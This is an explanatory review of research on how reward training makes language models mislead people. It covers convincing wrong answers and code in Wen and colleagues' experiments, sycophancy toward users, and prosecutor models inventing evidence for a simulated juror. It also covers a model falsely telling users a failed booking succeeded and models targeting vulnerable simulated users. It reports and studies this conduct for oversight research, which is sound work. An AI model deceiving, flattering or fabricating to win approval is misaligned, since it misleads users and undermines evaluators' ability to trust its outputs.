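Wen, Zhong and colleagues made this comparison on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because people without a time limit had already determined the right answers to the passage questions, and each program was run on about 34 tests.

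They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other from ordinary votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest official tests. They based this rule on a pilot study, in which judges had checked each program with two or three simple tests. The rule matched real judges' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the judges matched each other (0.63).

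Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computing students judged programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
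|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. If correctness didn't change at all, the first two columns imply that nearly all the extra approval in the last two rows went to wrong outputs. In the first row, judges accepted about 11 more wrong answers per hundred and rejected about 5 more right ones, which left them wrong more than half the time. Judges spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the base models', so they hadn't become careless.

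Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read the whole passage, so judges with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument, and training had improved the arguments. Both the base model and the trained model invented evidence, but the base model's was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model stuck to its answer and picked out quotations that seemed to support it. After one wrong answer about open-access journals, a judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

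The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. Judges couldn't easily follow it, so they relied on their own tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of these tests, while the base model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the base model's program passed 58.3% of the official ones. The model was rewarded in training for passing two easy tests, so it naturally learned to pass easy tests. It is more worrying that its wrong programs also passed tests that judges made up later.

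### Bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in this work's code. The code cut passages to roughly the first 500 tokens before giving them to the reading model. GPT-4o judged that in 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the right answer. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage, so they had no way to penalize an invented quotation. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

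The programming task had milder flaws. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and changed the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

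They attribute the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. That doesn't fit one of their own checks, in which they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, yet the pattern did not return. The full passage explains the big gain in accuracy, but the new model or the new prompts must explain why the small decline disappeared, unless that two-point decline was noise.

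They also didn't repeat the part with human judges. Their rerun shows that a model with the whole passage learns to be right more often, but its remaining wrong answers could still have become more convincing. Testing that would require people to judge those answers.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long article either. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they hadn't told the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception. The first point is partly convincing, because a reward model that never sees the passage reasonably imitates a rater who doesn't read it. Hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question is harder to justify. The paper mentioned neither choice and called the setup standard.

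Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on the judgments of hired annotators.

The bugs change the explanation for the judges' verdicts, but the judges did accept many more wrong answers after training. The reading experiment is best understood as showing what a model learns from approval when neither the model nor its reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy then adds nothing to the score, so the model can raise it only by becoming more persuasive. It is unknown how often ordinary training resembles this.

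The programming result is more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete, but the reward was a rule the researchers wrote, not human approval. Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for actual correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled judges far less often when they were wrong. If those runs used the same shortened inputs, the shortening can't be the only cause, and the flawed reward must have contributed.

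### Agreeing with mistaken users

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five released chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. When users responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

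To see whether human approval could be responsible, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature affected which answer people preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

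Optimizing answers for approval had mixed effects. The researchers used Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgments, to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. The chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to tailor its feedback on an argument to whether the user liked it. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training probably contributed.

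Another of their experiments is closer to persuasion. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared convincing answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. For each misconception, they had a model write 4,096 false answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these false answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections explained nothing, so this figure doesn't measure a preference for agreement alone. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the false answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

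Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can't account for their mistakes, because they weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions. But they couldn't look anything up, and some may have believed the same misconceptions, in which case familiarity would have made them more likely to choose the false answer.

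A reward model with this weakness can also fail to choose a true answer when one is available. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception. Claude 2's reward model chose a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, while a perfect judge would have had to choose one for only about 25%.

### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

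OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that these ratings can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy yet and released the update because of the users' response. Users' approval was a poor check on a model trained to win that approval, because sycophancy would raise its score in both training and testing.

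This is the best-known example of a cue that emerged in a widely used product without anyone asking for it. It doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The people giving the ratings were judging replies to their own messages, so they had a personal reason to enjoy agreement that an annotator judging a stranger's conversation usually lacks.

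### Do people ask for agreement?

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined human preferences, taking into account whether agreement was appropriate. They used HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, which was collected from annotators in five countries. A language model graded each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and graded whether the user's claim was valid.

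In the largest group of comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Among the rest, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These rates are almost the same as those for the stronger and weaker cues in the earlier worked example, so training could amplify the preference considerably.

But much of that preference was reasonable. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

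| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Crowdworkers and the international annotators showed little or no preference for responses that endorsed invalid moral claims, but visitors to the voting site showed a strong one. The groups judged different conversations under different instructions, so the difference may not come from the people. Even so, it is risky to assume that there is a single human preference for sycophancy.

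Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could learn the wrong rule even when people's choices are reasonable. If users are right in most of the training examples, the simple rule "agree with the user" predicts the preferred response well, and a reward model might keep applying it when the user is wrong.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove this risk. The same researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. Under the instructions for social harmony, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 37.9% for neutral instructions and 36.9% for instructions favouring the opposite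 values. The effect was small even though the values were chosen to produce it, but it was still growing when training stopped.

### Which cues do reward models exaggerate?

A reward model may favour a cue because human judges preferred it, or because the model exaggerated their preference. Better judges might fix the first problem, and could help with the second by labelling examples that correct the error. Bharadwaj and colleagues can separate these cases because both people and reward models judged their matched pairs of answers. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and tested four reward models trained on the same data.

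People chose the padded version of an answer 33.7% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. A language model had produced the padded version by lengthening an answer without being asked to add anything useful. This result is compatible with the votes for longer answers in chatbot comparisons, because the longer answers there often contained more information. The reward models seem to have learned to favor length whether or not it comes with useful information.

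The difference between people and reward models was as large for jargon. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as a bias towards jargon, but 47.5% is close to neutral. Training on these scores would fail to remove jargon that readers dislike, but it wouldn't clearly add more.

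The reward models favoured vague answers, which touched on many points without detail, about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Three of the researchers provided the human preferences for this comparison because the questions needed expertise, so it is weak evidence about lay judges. The reward models' strong preference for lists, at 89.5%, matched people's.

Unexpectedly, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, while commercial chatbots acting as judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these chatbots to save money could therefore make sycophancy worse.

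In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they could check directly whether a cue led a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. They did not compare the reward models with people.

They tested the effect of length by having a model make correct answers to school mathematics problems almost three times as long. An older reward model then scored the correct answer above a wrong one more often than before. Several newer reward models did so less often, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and had overcorrected. Training a model with one of these newer reward models would encourage short answers, even if they were somewhat less accurate.

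All five reward models scored answers lower when they were hedged. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Human preferences probably contributed to this, since Zhou and colleagues found a bias against hedging in human preference data, but without human judgements of the same answers, we can't tell how much the reward models add to that bias.

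To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly without help, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. This fits the worry about learning a simple rule, because the reward models had scored the right answer higher without the suggestion.

The audits also found biases that few persuasion researchers would have looked for. Reward models scored the same answer somewhat differently depending on its place in a list of options. Their scores also shifted slightly with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models.

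| Cue | What people chose | What reward models scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Usually the shorter version | The padded version in one audit, but some newer models penalize length |
| Lists | The list | The list, about as often as people |
| Jargon | Usually the plainer version | Neither version clearly |
| Vagueness | Usually the specific version | The vague version |
| Agreement | Evenly split in matched pairs, weakly in favour in larger datasets | Evenly split in matched pairs, but often a user's wrong answer |
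| Absence of hedges | Plain statements, in the data Zhou and colleagues examined | Plain statements, even when wrong |

Some of these faults are fairly easy to repair. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on 1,500 examples in which the answer with added padding, jargon or vagueness was marked as worse. The share of pairs in which the answer with jargon scored higher fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure, and the share for padding fell from 60.1% to 45.2%.

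Fein and colleagues tried to reduce reward models' biases without retraining them. For each cue, they took the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on answers with and without the cue, and treated it as the direction that represents the cue. They then removed the part of each answer's activity that lay along this direction before the reward model scored the answer. This reduced the biases for length and hedging, but it failed for sycophancy. Removing the sycophancy direction to stop the reward models from endorsing users' mistakes also made them less likely to endorse users who were right. To recognize inappropriate agreement, a reward model must know whether the user is wrong, which it can't tell from the answer's surface features.

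### How much do finished models differ?

Reward models are only one influence on a finished chatbot, so their faults don't always appear in it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models released by the start of 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement with a doubtful claim. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the models. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday conversations. But the wide range suggests that developers can largely prevent sycophancy if they train against it, even though human feedback sometimes rewards it.

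The models also responded to signs of what the user wanted to hear. On average, they agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14% when the user seemed open to it. People's choices in the preference data also favored validation more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. This doesn't prove that the models learned the habit from those choices, because they could also have learned it from text by people who avoid arguments.

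Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. Personalization added little to persuasion in the political experiments, where the model had to change the person's mind, but information about what a person already thinks is more useful when a model gains approval by agreeing.

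## What happens when models are trained to change minds or win debates?

Agreeing with users can win their approval, but it earns no reward when a model is trained to change their beliefs. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with a reward for changing beliefs and tracked which ways of arguing became more common. The models played prosecutors in criminal trials, and another model played the juror.

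The cases were tried at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each has a fixed list of evidence that the prosecutor can see but the juror can't, so an auditor can tell invented facts from real ones. The prosecutor argues in three rounds, and after each one the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 for testing. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the total rise in the juror's probability. The researchers instructed the prosecutor to be honest.

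The neutral juror started at 50% belief, while the stubborn one started at 10% and was instructed to demand overwhelming proof. Against the stubborn juror, training increased the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger, leaving the juror's belief at about 96%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, the smaller model fabricated something in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials with the neutral one.

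In one case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45%, noting that nobody had seen the theft or confessed to it. The trained prosecutor then cited two pieces of evidence that were not on the evidence list. One was a note in one defendant's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The other was surveillance video from a public house, though no court of the period could have had video.

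The experiment made it unusually safe for the prosecutor to invent evidence, because the juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". A juror who followed them had to believe the note was real. The result therefore shows what models learn when a judge accepts evidence without question. The habit of inventing things also carried over to two tasks outside the training, in which the models tried to persuade a buyer to view a house and a patient to change their diet.

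### Which strategies earned the reward?

Wei and colleagues used a catalogue of 42 persuasion strategies, of which 31 were legitimate. The other 11 distort the facts, such as false promises, or pressure the listener, such as threats. To see which strategies worked, the researchers collected 8,800 trials with the stubborn juror. Some prosecutors had ordinary instructions, some had to use a single strategy, and some received the whole catalogue but were told not to use the illegitimate strategies. Another model recorded which strategies appeared in each trial.

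They then removed the average differences between cases, prosecutor models and instructions before correlating each strategy with the juror's final belief. Without that step, a strategy that prosecutors happened to use in strong cases would have looked persuasive. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting real evidence and "belief coercion" had some of the strongest positive correlations, and training had amplified these three the most. Logical appeals and anchoring also correlated with larger shifts. Legitimate arguments could therefore increase the prosecutor's reward, but the reward did not favor them over deception.

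These correlations don't isolate the effect of each strategy. Prosecutors often combine strategies, so one can look effective because of another. The prosecutor also sees the juror's doubts between rounds. If doubt prompts it to invent evidence, fabrication will be more common in trials that were already going badly and will look less effective than it is.

Belief coercion includes telling the juror what probability to assign. In a forgery case, the trained 8-billion-parameter model wrote that "the probability of guilt is now 98% or higher", which gives the juror a numerical anchor. Nobody told the model to use an anchor, but the instructions described the juror's beliefs as probabilities, which may have made the tactic easy to learn.

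### Deception or failure to notice?

A model that invents a confession might be able to tell that it is false, or it might have lost track of what the evidence list contains. Wei and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by taking 100 fabricated claims from each of three points in training (the start, middle and end) and asking the model from each point whether they were true. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, the researchers replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and demand a truthful answer.

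Late in training, the models' false claims were easier to recognise, but the models were worse at recognising any given set of false claims. All the models made more mistakes during a trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication comes partly from deception and partly from failing to notice that a claim is false.

The test during the trial can't cleanly separate lying from failing to recognize false evidence, because a model trained to win over the court might also lie when the judge questions it. Plain questions outside the trial avoid this problem, but training could have made the models readier to call anything true. Asking about genuine evidence as well would show whether they had lost the ability to tell it from false evidence.

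In a further experiment, the researchers added training in spotting fabrications. The models became almost perfect at it but used about as many illegitimate strategies as before, which suggests that failure to notice fabrications isn't the main cause. A model can evidently recognise a false claim when asked about it and still write one when doing so earns more reward.

### What reduced the fabrication?

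Telling the models which strategies were forbidden reduced their use of illegitimate ones by only 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Fine-tuning them first on 614 clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini helped more, but much of the benefit disappeared once training rewarded belief change alone. In one trial, a model wrote "No false claims or misrepresentation" in its reasoning, then relied on an invented letter in its argument.

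Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each illegitimate strategy that an auditing model found. Moving the stubborn juror from 10% to certainty earns 0.9, so three penalties would cancel the largest possible gain. The table shows the results after 200 steps of training with this penalty. All four models' instructions listed the forbidden strategies.

| Model and preparation | Illegitimate strategies per trial | Juror's shift in belief |
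|---|---|---|
| Smaller, no examples | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Smaller, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Larger, no examples | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Larger, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Combining instructions, clean examples and penalties gave the best trade-off. It was still less persuasive than training without a penalty, which had increased the shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. In the stolen-clothes case, a prosecutor trained with penalties kept to points such as the defendants' denials and the fact that the clothes were found under a bed. The juror went to 35% after one round and 82% after two, and voted to convict.

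The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. One possible reason is that the penalty did not increase when a strategy was repeated, so a model that had invented one witness could invent a second without further penalty. The same auditor supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so the models could have learned to write falsehoods that it missed. However, human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 trials, including some by penalised models, so large-scale evasion is unlikely.

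### Customers, voters and chatbot users

Falsehoods increased much less in other training runs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o mini played 20 people who chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winners. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

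The best-known figure from this work is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same method. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, 7 of their 20 comparisons showed less harmful content after training. Populist rhetoric rose in every comparison, so it was a more dependable result of this training than false claims.

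El and Zou also tested one trained model on people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 paired comparisons. That is 56.2%, close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. This is good evidence that something the model learned works on people, but false claims can't be the main reason. The auditor found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. If people had chosen all of those pitches instead of half, the model would have gained just 1.3 points. Even if the auditor had missed as many false claims as it caught, they would explain less than half of the model's 6.2-point lead above 50%.

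In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model with a simulated user's thumbs up or down. In one task, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but its booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

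When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying. But training still rewarded it for avoiding bad news, so it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

The model could also learn to exploit only some users. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations resembling therapy, in which 2% of users were likely to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users and treated the others properly. It could tell them apart because the conversation included a description of the user's character. Paid annotators usually leave no such clues. The simulated users' weaknesses came from their instructions, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a rare weakness but doesn't measure how many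 people have it.

### Training with an opponent

An opponent can change which arguments succeed. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate copies of itself about short stories. The judge, which could read only the passages the debaters quoted, was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human judges' verdicts, so it had a closer link to human judgment than the juror in the Old Bailey trials. For comparison, the researchers trained a consultant, a model that argues for one answer with no opponent.

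Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, to remove its tendency to agree with the consultant. Before the fine-tuning, it had agreed 72% of the time, although the consultant argued for the right answer only half the time, so a consultant would have had little need to improve its arguments. They report that debate training encouraged stronger and more informative arguments than consultancy training did, and that only debate training made the judge more accurate, by 4 percentage points.

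One of their transcripts shows how a trained debater can still mislead without inventing evidence. To argue that a family was travelling to colonise planets as missionaries, the debater quoted a character saying "We can have all the babies we want". The quotation is genuine but doesn't mention missionary work. The opponent replied that the line was about having children and that the story gave no religious motive. A single transcript can't establish a general pattern, but this one suggests that when researchers check quotations against the source, a debater can gain more by stretching real evidence than by making it up.

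### Do simulated judges behave like people?

Nearly all of this training used models as judges. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared model judges with people on ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts and asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's mind. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

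The models agreed with one another much more than with people. This weakens a common check on simulated training, testing the trained arguer on a different model. Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they replaced their juror with a DeepSeek model, and *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that a small model trained to persuade one simulated listener also did better with others. Such success may only show that the arguer has learned what models have in common.

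Cheng and You also had 45 people review conversations with their simulated listener, and the reviewers generally found its changes of mind reasonable. That is a weaker test than asking whether the reviewers would have changed their own minds in the same way.

Simulated jurors also disagree with one another. The Old Bailey games come from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). When jurors saw the evidence most favourable to the prosecution first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 55.5% of cases after one round and Llama 3.3 70B in 84.9%, though both were told to follow Bayes' theorem. Training prosecutors against several kinds of simulated juror increased the average change in belief by 2.5% to 12% compared with training against Bayesian jurors alone. Such varied training makes a prosecutor less dependent on one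 juror's quirks, but it doesn't show that any of the jurors resembles a person.

A simulator can also reflect its designers' assumptions about persuasion. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) told their simulated listener to become permanently resistant to any strategy that the persuader repeated more than twice without progress. After each turn, they measured how strongly the listener leaned towards "yes" on questions such as whether the persuader understood its worries, and they rewarded any increase. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without that extra reward. A persuader trained this way should learn to avoid repetition, but only because the designers assumed that repetition fails.

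In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest shifted early and then went partway back. An ordinary model playing the listener moved 7.6 points towards a naive persuader's position, while a simulator that tracked a network of related beliefs moved 6.9 points away from it. The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best, so it could change which arguments training rewards.

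### Which tactics would work on people?

Comparing the two kinds of judge gives some idea of what would transfer.

| Tactic | Simulated judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Longer replies with links | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| New material, beyond the original post | Less persuasive | More persuasive |
| Assertive wording | No clear effect | Slightly more persuasive |
| Appeals to credibility | Given more weight than people give them | Mixed results |
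| Strong evidence first | More convictions | Late evidence more often has the advantage in mock trials |

The first three rows come from the forum study, which did not assign tactics at random. On that forum, adding an appeal to credibility to other strategies was correlated with more success. But Moore and colleagues found that appeals to authority were correlated with less persuasion, both in 32 of their own conversations and in 750 earlier debates. A model trained on simulated judges might therefore cite too many experts and open with its best evidence instead of saving some for the end. Length should transfer best, since it helped with both kinds of judge.

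The effect of invented evidence is the hardest to predict. Simulated jurors rewarded it, but telling models to fabricate did not make them more persuasive to people in the 2025 political experiments. The tasks differed as well as the judges. A model arguing about policy has plenty of true facts to use, so a false one adds little. A prosecutor with a weak case may have no true fact as persuasive as a signed confession. People with no time to check can also accept invented support, as the judges in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment did. Fabrication is most likely to work on people when one missing fact would settle the question and they can't look it up. The surveillance video probably wouldn't persuade them, because most people know that courts before 1913 had no such thing.

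The Old Bailey cases would make a good test, since almost nobody knows them and nobody's real beliefs are at stake. People could act as jurors and argue live with a prosecutor model from before training, after training for belief change alone, or after training with the penalty. The researchers would drop the assurance that all evidence is true and let half the jurors see the evidence list. Another version would replace each invented claim with a real item of similar length and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. If jurors found that version less convincing, the invented claims themselves had been persuading them. If they found it equally convincing, the argument's length or tone was probably responsible.

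If jurors' final probabilities had a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 565 people per version. That experiment would measure how well the learned tactics work on people, but not whether a model trained on people's verdicts would learn them. To test that, the researchers would need to fit a reward model to the human jurors' responses, train a new prosecutor on it and count the fabrications again.

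## Does an opponent cancel the advantage?

The Old Bailey prosecutors could invent a confession because nobody spoke for the defence. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving the model an opponent. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each earns a reward for exposing the other's tricks. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

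An opponent doesn't have to expose a trick every time to make it unprofitable. Suppose that a cue adds δ to the arguer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula if the opponent fails to expose it, and costs the arguer c if the opponent succeeds. If the opponent succeeds with probability q, the cue lowers the arguer's average score when

$$q > \frac{\delta}{\delta + c}$$

For the stronger cue in the earlier worked example, δ is 0.35. If the penalty for exposure, c, is 0.85, the opponent has to expose the debater only 29% of the time to cancel the advantage. Judges may punish a lie more heavily than that. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had instructed them to. If c is 2, exposure 15% of the time is enough.

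### Cues to rebut and cues to copy

An opponent can *rebut* a cue by showing the judge why it is misleading. It can quote a passage that contradicts a false claim, point out a confident speaker's mistake, put jargon into plain words or name a fallacy. It can't rebut length, polish or a neat layout, because there is nothing false about them, so it can only *copy* them. Complaining that the other answer is longer gives the judge little reason to reject it, so c is close to zero and the cue stays worth using no matter how much it is exposed. A long list of claims is a mixed case, since the opponent can rebut any one of them but seldom has room to answer them all.

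The table shows how copying affects verdicts if judges would otherwise choose the true side 60% of the time and the cue has a bonus of 0.35.

| Who uses the cue | Judges who choose the true side |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% |
| Only the true side | 68% |
| Only the false side | 51% |
| Both sides | 60% |

The cue helps each side whatever the other does, so both would learn to use it in training. The two bonuses then cancel and the verdict again depends on the merits, but the cue may also make the merits harder to judge. If padding on both sides halved the advantage of being right, the true side would win 55% of the time instead of 60%.

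The model would also finish training with the habit of padding its speeches. That matters less if its users never see a debate, and *AI safety via debate* points out that they don't need to, since a trained model can simply state its answer. The model may or may not carry the habit over to its answers.

### A cue on one side only

Liu and colleagues' detective debates measure how much a cue helps when only one side has it. In each debate, both sides set the scene, argue their case and reply to each other, for six turns in all. There are 68 debates, 17 for each of four stories. One of the 17 is plain, and the other 16 give each of four cues to either the true or the false side, in two versions. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and named the culprit.

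The fallacies included straw men and false dilemmas. The verbose versions added a supporting reason as well as words, so they don't test length alone.

| Cue | Shift towards the side with the cue, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

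None of the four cues has a statistically significant effect by itself, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one. The differences between them are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.96), so a developer can't use the table to decide which cue to worry about most.

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker had the cue and 49.7% of the time when the opponent had it. The pooled figure is half that difference, or 8.6 points. In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, but only 72 people judged those debates, so that figure could easily be off by ten points. It is therefore weak evidence that the cues helped only the second speaker.

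Judges named the culprit in about 51% of the plain debates, which is roughly chance. Liu and colleagues had made the task hard by pairing the culprit with the innocent suspect whom the story's readers most often thought guilty. The totals they report imply that judges were right roughly 60% of the time when the cue was on the true side and 43% when it was on the false side. Because the two cases were so close on their merits, even a modest cue could change which side most judges chose.

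### Did judges see through it?

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. The 30% who correctly named the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, while the others had chosen it 63% of the time (p = 0.014). If spotting the cue caused that difference, about 85% of judges would have had to spot it to remove its advantage.

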